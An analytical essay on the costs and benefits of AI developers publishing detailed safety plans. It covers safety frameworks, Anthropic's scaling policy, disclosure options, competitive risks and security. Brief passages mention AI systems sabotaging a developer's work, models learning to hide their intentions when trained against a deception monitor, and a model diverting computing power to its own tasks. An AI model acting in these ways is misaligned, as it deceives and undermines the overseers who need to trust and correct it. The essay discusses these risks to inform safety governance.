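# The costs of publishing detailed AI safety plans

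## What AI developers publish about safety and what they hold back

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work about as well as people do, and then superintelligence, which would do it far better. They regard the project as dangerous. AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) notes that the chief executives of the first three agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The companies publish a great deal about safety, some of it very detailed, but none has published an account of how it means to get from today's systems to superintelligence without a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found no explicit strategy for keeping AGI under control at any of them in the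 public record up to June 2026.

Some of what is missing may exist in private, and the companies may have good reasons not to publish it. Judging those reasons requires knowing what a plan would contain and what the published documents contain instead.

### Plans and the documents that resemble them

A safety plan describes what a developer will do to keep its AI systems from causing a catastrophe. It includes the steps, the conditions for taking them, and the people and money assigned to them. An end-to-end plan covers the whole period from today's systems to superintelligence, including what happens if a step fails.

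The closest that most large developers come to publishing a detailed safety plan is a safety framework, a standing policy that links dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself) and sets two thresholds in each. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced the company's first model at the Critical level, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then.

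A roadmap is a list of safety goals with target dates. The developer grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as binding. In February 2026, Anthropic added to its roadmap the goal of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the goal as completed on 6 October.

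In a risk report, a developer periodically assesses how dangerous its current models are and explains why it is continuing its work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a long chapter on misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. The chapter presents an argument based on eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also includes a review of that argument by Claude, Anthropic's model.

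Developers publish a system card alongside a model that describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Meta calls its version a preparedness report. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta promises to publish one for each frontier release, with test results and its reasons for releasing the model, but it may redact parts to protect trade secrets.

Developers also publish research agendas, which set out the problems a team wants to solve and the methods it hopes will work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from 2025, runs to about 80,000 words, according to a Future of Life Institute survey of company strategies. Its main proposal is to train the model not to acquire bad aims and to surround it with monitoring and access controls meant to stop harm if the training fails. The team writes that many of the research problems remain open and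 puts superintelligence outside the paper's scope.

People often confuse safety frameworks with safety plans. AISafety.info's useful comparison of "safety plans", for example, covers three safety frameworks. A framework specifies what must happen once a test comes back positive. Unlike a plan, it does not specify which research to do first, how many people to assign to it, or what to do if the research fails.

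### How safety frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of these documents, and its count was still twelve developers in September 2026.

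Of the remaining eight signatories (out of twenty), METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six as having published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two are IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not signatories and have no framework either.

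The number of companies publishing safety policies has stopped growing, but the companies keep revising them, and the European Union and California now attach legal duties to them. The policies also differ more than their shared name suggests. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

### What the most detailed framework leaves out

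Reviewers for the 2026 index judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of those they read, which makes it a fair place to look for gaps. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. At its centre is a table that pairs four levels of capability with what Anthropic will do alone and with what it thinks every developer ought to be able to show. In shortened form:

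| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do | What any developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections or better ones: filters on dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks | Neither product use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe by individuals or small teams significantly likelier |
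| A substitute for the rare experts behind new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same, against well-funded attackers too |
| AI with wide access and enough autonomy to commit serious sabotage | Describe capabilities, monitoring and overall risk in its risk reports | The AI will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
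| Automation, or dramatic acceleration, of the work of top research teams, including AI research | Ambitious security projects; logs of all critical AI development, which AI then analyses; alignment assessments; external review of risk reports | Neither users, states, company insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

The table stops where the hard part of an end-to-end plan would begin. A model reaches the last row if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. At that point, AI systems would be doing much of the work of building their successors, and the table has no row for those successors. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced. The last row is not a remote prospect. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was finding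 it increasingly difficult to confidently rule out a lower threshold, the automation of an entry-level researcher's job.

For now, the policy is much clearer about who decides. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what follows for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the point that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway. Outsiders cannot know in advance how strong a "strong argument" has to be. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on this and would prefer third parties to settle it, but no outside body yet has that power over the whole industry. Other frameworks are looser still. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute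 complained that OpenAI's leadership can override its own safety advisory group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against executives' wishes.

If its safeguards fall short, Anthropic commits to a delay in two situations, both involving models in the last row. In the first, it has a clear lead over every competitor, and the commitment lapses when it no longer believes it has one. In the second, all the relevant competitors can already make strong safety arguments and Anthropic cannot yet match them. In any other situation, it would "strongly consider" a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy contained a broader promise to pause, before the rewrite of February 2026. There is no procedure for the case an outsider might worry about most, in which the company finds that a model it already relies on has been sabotaging its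 work. Developers also disagree about how drastic the remedy should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some frameworks provide for deleting a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, while others provide only for pausing development.

Company leaders have recently published essays that partly fill this gap. The first of three goals in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on the alignment problem, and find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman added that superintelligence should be limited in how capable it becomes relative to people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restates a three-step proposal: outside evaluators working inside each company, joint control of the pace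 of AI by democratic governments and industry, and coordination between the United States and China. These essays do state strategy, but OpenAI's goal is far less specific than a sequence of steps with conditions attached, and two of Amodei's three steps depend on governments.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that at the end of November Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. The Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the company free to do this whenever it likes, so nobody could have used the policy to predict when it would.

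### A withheld plan and a missing plan

When a company hasn't published what it would do, it may be keeping its plan private, or nobody may have worked one out yet. Anthropic attributes the vagueness of its thresholds to the second problem, saying that AI is moving too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough.

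The 2026 index asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping AGI "controllable, safe and beneficial". OpenAI answered that it had published one and linked to a post of principles about 3,000 words long. Meta linked to its safety framework. Z.ai and Anthropic both chose "Yes, internally", an option that came with a request to explain why the plan was not public. Z.ai replied that the field was developing rapidly and that many uncertainties remained. Anthropic's explanation was a link to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is public. Whoever filled in the form may have ticked the wrong box, or Anthropic may have an internal plan separate from the linked document.

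Answers like these cannot separate the two cases, since ticking a box in a survey takes no effort and no outsider can check the answer. A developer's admission against its own interest is better evidence. Google DeepMind's safety team wrote in a 2024 post, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, that its research bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". I don't think the record supports a general claim, but the admission fits a common situation in large organisations, where memos, budgets and the opinions of a few senior people exist but nobody has joined them into a plan.

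The difference between withholding a safety plan and not having one matters because the reasons for secrecy all apply only to a written plan. A rival cannot copy a plan that nobody has written, and a terrorist cannot get ideas from it. A company without a plan can still suffer from admitting it, but the harm is to its reputation.

### Four choices about disclosure

A developer that has a safety plan can publish all of it. Anthropic does this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it also publishes marked-up comparisons of recent versions.

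A developer can keep a full version of a document and publish a redacted one, as Anthropic does with its risk reports. Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Since July, it has required itself to disclose the existence of each redaction.

A developer can give its full safety plan to a regulator or reviewer who must keep it confidential. The public often gets a summary. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the publicly available summary of its Safety & Security Framework under the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Zhu notes that companies that sign the code must send each update of their framework to the EU's AI Office.

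Or it can show the plan to nobody outside the company.

A developer can combine the middle two options. Once a model reaches the last row of Anthropic's table, and the public risk report omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. The reviewer then publishes an opinion, including on whether the cuts were reasonable. This way, readers don't have to rely only on the company's word for why material is missing, because somebody independent has read it. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had already agreed to be open with the public within limits, and to give trusted actors, including governments, more detailed information that the companies could not publish.

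### The argument for withholding

A developer that chooses to show its plan to nobody needs an argument along these lines:

1. Publishing the plan has a real cost. Rivals or foreign states could learn from it, some of its contents could be dangerous in anyone's hands, plaintiffs or political opponents could use it, or the company could later have to break a public promise.
2. Redaction or confidential disclosure cannot avoid that cost.
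3. The cost outweighs what outsiders would gain.
4. So the developer is justified in withholding the plan.

Step 1 is easy to accept, but it doesn't justify withholding a whole plan by itself. If blacking out two paragraphs would remove the danger, the danger justifies blacking out only those paragraphs. Z.ai's explanation does not establish even Step 1. Z.ai cites uncertainty about the solutions, which is a reason to label a plan as provisional, and names no harm that publishing one would cause.

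The argument depends much more on step 2, and developers' own practice counts against a blanket refusal to disclose. Anthropic already protects its training methods while letting outsiders read about its risks. A defender of secrecy can answer that a risk report covers existing models, whereas in a plan for superintelligence the overall strategy may be the sensitive part. If a company intended, for example, to reach some capability before a rival state and then use the lead to slow everyone down, redaction would leave little to publish. That is a fair answer to the case for redaction, but it is weaker against confidential disclosure, where the defender has to show that the reviewer would leak the plan or is the very party the company fears.

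Step 3 leaves open whose costs count. A lawsuit or a lost commercial advantage mainly hurts the company, while a recipe for a weapon endangers everyone. A company can rationally decide not to publish even when publishing would make the world better off. In that case, the argument explains the secrecy but doesn't justify it. Amodei himself counts better public oversight among the benefits of sharing detailed risk analyses.

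The argument could also hold for one part of a plan, such as how a company guards its model weights, but fail for another, such as who has the authority to stop a training run.

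## What outsiders gain from a published plan

The last step in the argument for withholding a safety plan is to weigh the cost of publishing it against what outsiders would gain. Outsiders could gain five different things, only some of which require releasing the plan to the general public.

| Benefit | Who needs to read the plan |
|---|---|
| Finding errors | A few qualified people, as long as the company doesn't pick them all |
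| Letting developers copy each other's safeguards | Safety staff at other companies, including companies that don't exist yet |
| Giving regulators something to build on | Officials; a wider audience once legislators start writing rules |
| Letting affected people consent or object | The public, mostly by way of journalists and campaigners |
| Leaving a record to judge conduct by | Anyone free to compare it with what the company later does, and to publish the result |

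### The 2022 challenge

In August 2022, OpenAI published a blog post on how it meant to keep AI systems from becoming misaligned. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of AI causing human extinction, disagreed with OpenAI's approach of using AI that is not yet well aligned to help align AI. But MIRI's leaders were glad that OpenAI had a plan and had published it. In Bensinger and Yudkowsky (2022), *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, they asked Anthropic and DeepMind to come up with plans, write them down and announce them too. The plans could branch wherever the companies expected to learn something important later. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one.

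The post accepts two reasons for being vague about some steps. First, a good idea can sound strange, and a short public document may not have room to defend it. Readers who meet a weak version first may dismiss the idea for good. Second, a plan may depend on the company's private theory of how AGI will work, and publishing that theory could help others build AGI sooner. Neither reason excuses vagueness about the whole plan. MIRI still wanted something much more concrete than a promise to work out how to build AGI and then be especially careful. A company could meet that standard in a few pages without describing any technique that a rival would want.

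The post argues, in part, that writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where it can notice that some conflict or that new evidence has overturned others. The company would get this benefit even if it never published the plan. Publication adds debate across the field and a kind of competition over whose plan is the most sensible.

The post also challenged readers to write their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before MIRI published any. MIRI hoped to learn how much of its criticism others would have come up with anyway. If only one small group can spot a fatal flaw, no one else will catch it when that group misses it.

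### Two documents that readers changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, set its highest capability threshold partly by whether AI had doubled the rate of progress. Readers noted that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. Because progress also depends on computing power, researchers could double their output without doubling the rate of progress, so a company could cross the threshold considerably earlier under the second reading. Anthropic chose the first reading in version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April. Readers had also found the policy unclear on whether Anthropic could pause development when the policy didn't require it to, and Anthropic stated in the new version that it can.

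Anthropic says that neither edit significantly changed the substance. The case shows that outsiders catch mistakes a company has missed, including in the definition that triggers its heaviest obligations. But one careful reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could have caught both, so the case doesn't show that finding such mistakes takes a large audience.

The second document was a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm also had to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping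 its developer's control.

Within days, outside readers had found specific faults. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected many of them and set the draft beside the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress:

- The independent evaluators who check models could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
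- A court deciding whether to block a model had to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- The draft overrode many state laws on frontier AI and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.
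- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need a new act of Congress.

Hashim also credited the draft with improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security and on automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, had answered by 19 October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the statement. Cimino promised new wording on state law that would leave states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators, and said it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, but mostly defended the draft on blocking models. Mowshowitz thought the reply dealt with details and missed the central problem. Amodei conceded more in December, writing that the clause overriding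 state law had been too broad and that the text should not have looked like a finished bill, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Amodei denied that the company had given up on stricter regulation.

This was a bill rather than a safety plan, and Anthropic did not choose to publish it. The episode is still better evidence than version 3.1 that publication matters, because the critics objected to the bill's substance and the company made concessions on it. The critics also drew on one another's work and on a public rival bill.

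### Safeguards that others can copy

Anthropic has said since 2024 that it wants other companies to draw on its policy. In October 2024, it published non-binding descriptions of safeguards it was still building. To prevent misuse, it planned to vet customers who needed looser restrictions, screen requests and answers in real time, review conversations afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. In one possible design, a small, inexpensive model would scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. To protect its model weights, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. It left out details that might have helped an attacker.

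A competent safety team at another developer could use a published plan as a starting point. Only developers benefit in this way, and those that trust each other could share far more detail in private. Publication also reaches those left out of private exchanges, including small firms, foreign firms, and firms that nobody would invite, which may need the help most. Whether published frameworks have changed what developers do is a separate question.

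### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for making developers disclose what they know about risk. It followed Governor Gavin Newsom's request in September 2024 for three academics to advise the state on governing AI. California has since passed a disclosure law.

Developers know more than anyone else about their own models, so a government has to rely on what they say. But developers also have money at stake, and earlier industries in that position misled the public. In 1954, tobacco companies paid for public statements stressing how uncertain the danger of smoking was, while their privately funded research confirmed the danger. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues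 conclude that developers should disclose their risks and safety practices, that independent evaluators should check these disclosures, and that the law should protect employees who report problems.

The paper also argues for publishing the information in many cases, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm, and governments have few people to look for it. Disclosing it only to an agency or an accredited auditor may suit some purposes. Governments can use the information to decide which AI to buy, design rules, and choose where to enforce them. A confidential copy would work well for buying and enforcement, but less well for designing rules, because rules also bind people who never saw the copy and can't tell whether the rules fit the facts.

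They also expect publication to start what they call a "race to the top" among companies. Once safety practices are public and somebody has checked them, a company that cuts corners stands out, so companies have a reason to match the best. In response to common objections, they argue that developers lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and can give commercial secrets to a government that is able to protect them. They add that general descriptions of risk rarely help an attacker, but that developers should report specific vulnerabilities first to those who can fix them. In their view, AI companies publish so little that they could disclose more without giving up much else. In a 2024 index they cite, major developers scored an average of 47 per cent for openness about risks and 31 per cent for openness about their efforts to reduce them.

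The tobacco and oil examples support only part of the argument for publishing safety plans, because those companies hid findings about products they were already selling. Much of a safety plan describes what a company intends to do, which no laboratory test can confirm. But an evaluator can check whether the plan's assumptions hold today, whether the company has assigned people and money to it, and whether managers are following the early steps. The paper itself warns that disclosure alone does not produce accountability, and it cites critics of "transparency washing", in which disclosure becomes a substitute for real change.

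Some developers now accept the need for verification. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reported that Amodei had warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Amodei supports five measures, including mandatory audits and outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Very few outsiders would have that access, though.

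### Consent and a record

Two of the benefits depend much more on the public. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society once it is in wide use. People can only consent or object collectively, through elections, laws and protest. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI, and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. No panel of reviewers could consent on behalf of such a divided population. An elected government has a better claim to do so, but voters can hold it responsible only if they know what it agreed to.

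For this purpose, the public needs to know what the company is trying to build, how much risk of catastrophe it will accept, what would make it stop, and who decides. The public doesn't need to know the design of a monitoring system.

A published plan lets people compare what a company does with what it said it would do. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. These counted as lapses only because the policy had set a standard. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) pointed out that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and asked whether it had benefited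 from people relying on them. The reviewer could compare the versions because the old ones were still public.

A published safety policy also helps employees who report a breach of it, because they can point to a text that everyone can check. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower laws cover only illegal acts, and that a company may not be breaking any law when it releases a model in breach of its own safety policy. They suggest that legislators consider broader protection.

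### Could a few readers be briefed in private?

The strongest objection is that hardly anyone reads these documents closely, and a company could just brief the people who do. A commenter under MIRI's challenge doubted that online forums could be expected to review difficult work seriously, since that takes a lot of time and dedication. Much of the close reading does come from a small circle that includes METR, GovAI, the Future of Life Institute and a few independent writers. The objection largely holds for technical errors, because ten experts with the full plan would probably find more of them than ten thousand people with a summary.

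The leaked bill comes close to testing the second half. Cimino said Anthropic had already shared the draft with "a small number of congressional offices" working on AI, so it had some informed readers before the leak. Those offices may have raised the same faults in private, but Anthropic announced a rewrite only after the text became public, and the most damaging criticisms came from people outside those offices. A company that chooses its readers is unlikely to choose the ones most hostile to it, and it can't always know which expertise it lacks.

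People who read a plan privately also face pressures that public readers don't. Another commenter under the MIRI post, drawing on many interviews with people who write on such forums, opposed even a norm of showing organisations a draft before criticising them. The commenter said this norm had already kept important criticism from appearing, because it doubled or tripled the effort of publishing. Someone who needs the company's permission to see a plan has more to lose, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid them to speak at all. Bensinger added that private discussion between people who disagree "scales a lot more poorly" than public argument.

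A published plan also benefits many people who never read it closely. Few voters will read a safety plan, but many will hear about it from someone who has, provided that person is free to talk. Publication also reaches some readers who can't be briefed privately because nobody knows yet who they are. For example, the people who compared Anthropic's 2026 policy with its 2023 promises didn't need the company to have briefed them in 2023.

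The objection does show that when a benefit depends on a very detailed plan, usually only a few people need to read it. A company could therefore give experts the full plan and the public a shorter account of its aims, its limits and who makes the decisions. An outside reviewer could vouch for the shorter version, much as Anthropic's policy already requires for some risk reports.

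## What rivals and foreign states could learn from a plan

Anyone shortening a safety plan for the public would first consider cutting whatever a competitor could use, which depends on what the competitor already knows. A plan that covered development up to superintelligence would contain at least five kinds of information: the research the developer is betting on, its training methods, the dates and computing power it expects, its security measures, and the conditions under which it would stop. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service would learn a lot from some of these and almost nothing from others.

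The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguished between kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He favoured sharing safety techniques, goals and governance arrangements, but considered sharing algorithms and source code much riskier once advanced AI was close, because developers would then differ in little except data and computing power. Suppose a developer has nearly finished a superintelligent system and needs six more months to build and test the means of controlling it. It can take that time if it has a year's lead, but with only a month's lead, taking it would mean letting someone less careful go first.

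The best public-interest reason for keeping anything from rivals is that everyone is worse off if a developer loses the time it needed to make its system safe.

### Safety research that also makes models more useful

Research directions are often easy to share. Developers already publish agendas, present papers and advertise for staff in the areas they care about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn, except sensitive intellectual property, puts each party at little or no competitive disadvantage. Contributors to the paper include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

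The exception covers a lot, because much safety research also makes models more capable. The standard example is scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. Developers train models partly by having them attempt a task many times and rewarding the better attempts. In mathematics and programming, software can often check which attempts are right. No such software exists for legal briefs or research proposals, so training on those tasks depends on how good the judge is. A better judge would help catch a model that was cutting corners or deceiving people, but it would also provide a better training signal and so produce a more capable model.

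OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes an experiment relevant to both safety and performance. OpenAI trained strong models to write text that weaker models could check, and people then found the text easier to check as well. OpenAI presented this as a way to make models more helpful. An older example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare them. Researchers developed it with alignment in mind, and it helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses it as its example of safety research that improves performance as a side effect.

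At least one Chinese competitor, DeepSeek, has benefited from a method that Anthropic published. In 2022, Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles and those judgments are used in training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used this approach for tasks where no outside tool could check the answers, and it significantly improved the model's performance in subjective evaluations. DeepSeek also credited it with "notable alignment effects". Anthropic's paper therefore probably helped a competitor and also made that competitor's model better behaved.

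A plan reveals less than a research paper does. A rival learns almost nothing from a statement that the developer will train models to check one another's work, because that idea has been public for years. The rival would like to know which version worked when the developer tried it, at what scale, and which versions wasted six months. A plan that lists the staff and money for each approach reveals some of this, even if it leaves out every technique. For example, if a developer published its decision to move 200 researchers from one approach to another, its rivals would learn which approach it had lost confidence in.

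### The safety research that stays inside

Developers already keep some safety research to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects accounts from current and former employees. A former OpenAI policy researcher described growing obstacles to publishing, especially for anyone who had found a problem without a solution. One Anthropic researcher described a policy of publishing safety work even when it hurt the company commercially, but said that not all of it was published. The essay also cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had become wary of publishing papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models.

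According to the essay, most unpublished work goes unpublished because writing a paper takes time and many results are too small to be worth the effort. The worry is "safety hoarding", in which a company withholds an important result to benefit its marketing, public relations or position with regulators.

A commenter doubted that companies would profit from hoarding safety research, because a customer gains almost nothing by choosing the supplier less likely to cause human extinction. That risk falls on everyone, whichever supplier the customer picks. The author replied that dangerous behaviour can also make a product worse. For example, a model that diverts computing power to its own tasks is both a warning sign for humanity and an expense for the customer. Together, these points suggest that companies are most likely to hoard research they can sell, such as work on reliability and monitoring,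 and have less reason to hoard ideas about controlling a superintelligence. A 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, described in the essay, found a similar motive among makers of self-driving cars, which were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much research they withhold. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which analyses 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439 on generative AI, warns that research findings increasingly stay internal, but counting published papers can't show how much goes unpublished. Withholding findings is harmful because several teams may be solving the same problem at once, and a company that never hears of a fix will go ahead without it.

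### Training methods, dates and computing power

Training methods are the easiest part of a plan to leave out, because they are valuable to a rival and a reader can judge most of a safety plan without them. Outsiders do need some facts about training, such as whether a developer trains its model against the same monitor it uses to detect deception, since that could teach the model to hide its intentions. The developer can answer that question with a yes or no, without describing its methods.

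Publishing dates would reveal more to rivals than publishing figures for computing power. Rivals can already estimate a company's computing power from satellite photographs of its data centres and from what it tells investors, but they can't so easily guess when it expects to reach a particular capability. If a plan stated that AI would replace the developer's research staff by next June, rivals would learn that a developer with private evidence thinks this is possible and close.

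News of that kind can be enough to prompt a competitor to start work. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Ding uses a mathematical model to work out how a lab would behave if its safety warnings had this effect. The lab has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. It may also have a valuable technical lead, which the evidence doesn't directly reveal. Warning the public costs the lab *k* in checking and preparation and brings it a benefit *b*. The benefit combines what the lab gains when others protect themselves with any outside reward for reporting. With probability *x*, the warning makes a rival speed up, and the lab then loses *K*. It publishes when

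*b* − *k* ≥ *Kx*

Labs with a lead have more to lose (a larger *K*), so they keep quiet more often. The rival knows this, so it treats a published warning as weaker evidence of a lead than the dangerous finding alone would be. In Ding's numerical example, the chance that the lab has a lead is 70 per cent given a dangerous finding, but only 60 per cent given a published warning. With *b* = 4, most of it an outside reward, and *K* = 3 for labs with a lead and 1 for the rest, the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. A lab with a lead therefore publishes only if *k* is below about 2.2, compared with about 3.4 for a lab without one.

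Ding then adds a confidential channel for warning the people who can protect against the danger. The rival can't see these warnings, but they give only two-thirds as much protection as public ones.

| | Public warnings only | Public and confidential warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Labs with a lead that report a danger | 18% | 31% |
| Other labs that report a danger | 28% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | 61% | 8% |
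| Fall in the probability of an accident | 0.02 percentage points | 0.16 percentage points |

Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured the real ones. In the model, a lab that would itself suffer from an accident, and gets no outside reward for warning, warns only when the protection outweighs the extra racing, so its warnings make accidents less likely on average. Outside rewards, including publicity, can reverse this result. When Ding raises *b* from 4 to 7 by increasing the reward, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings make accidents more likely overall. Sam Altman hinted at such a motive in 2026, when he called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, "fear-based marketing".

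Forecasts also help governments and the public prepare, which is why Bostrom judged openness about capabilities to have mixed effects. They would show a government when to take over a project, so a company that fears nationalisation has a reason to keep them private. A plan can avoid revealing most of a company's forecasts by tying its steps to capabilities instead of dates, as safety frameworks do.

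### Security measures and stolen weights

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains a full description of it. Only the key, which is easy to change, should need to be secret. The same test applies to an AI company's defences. If publishing a safeguard's design would defeat it, the safeguard was already weak, since a spy or a departing employee could also reveal the design. Some details, though, would help only an intruder, such as the names of the administrators, the software version on a particular server, or a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

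In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of security controls that gave their categories and purposes but not their configurations. Besides shared approvals and fake weights, the company planned to divide sensitive material into compartments, let only approved software run on staff computers, buy hardware directly from vetted manufacturers, hire outsiders to simulate break-ins, and sweep its offices for surveillance devices. A spy who reads that Anthropic plants fake weights still doesn't know which files are fake, and now has to suspect all of them. Anthropic said that many of the controls were already in place but didn't say which, so nobody could use the list to find the gaps.

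The most sensitive part of a plan is its account of gaps, because describing how to fix a weakness also reveals it. AI has made such disclosures riskier. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of research, describes how the model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A developer can reasonably keep quiet about a specific flaw until the flaw is fixed.

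It is harder to judge whether a plan should disclose the limits of a defence. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. That change could prompt a foreign intelligence service to recruit an employee, though any competent service would already have thought of doing so. Legislators and the public, however, may not have realised that the standard offered no assurance against a state with someone on the inside. Writing in a personal capacity in February, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

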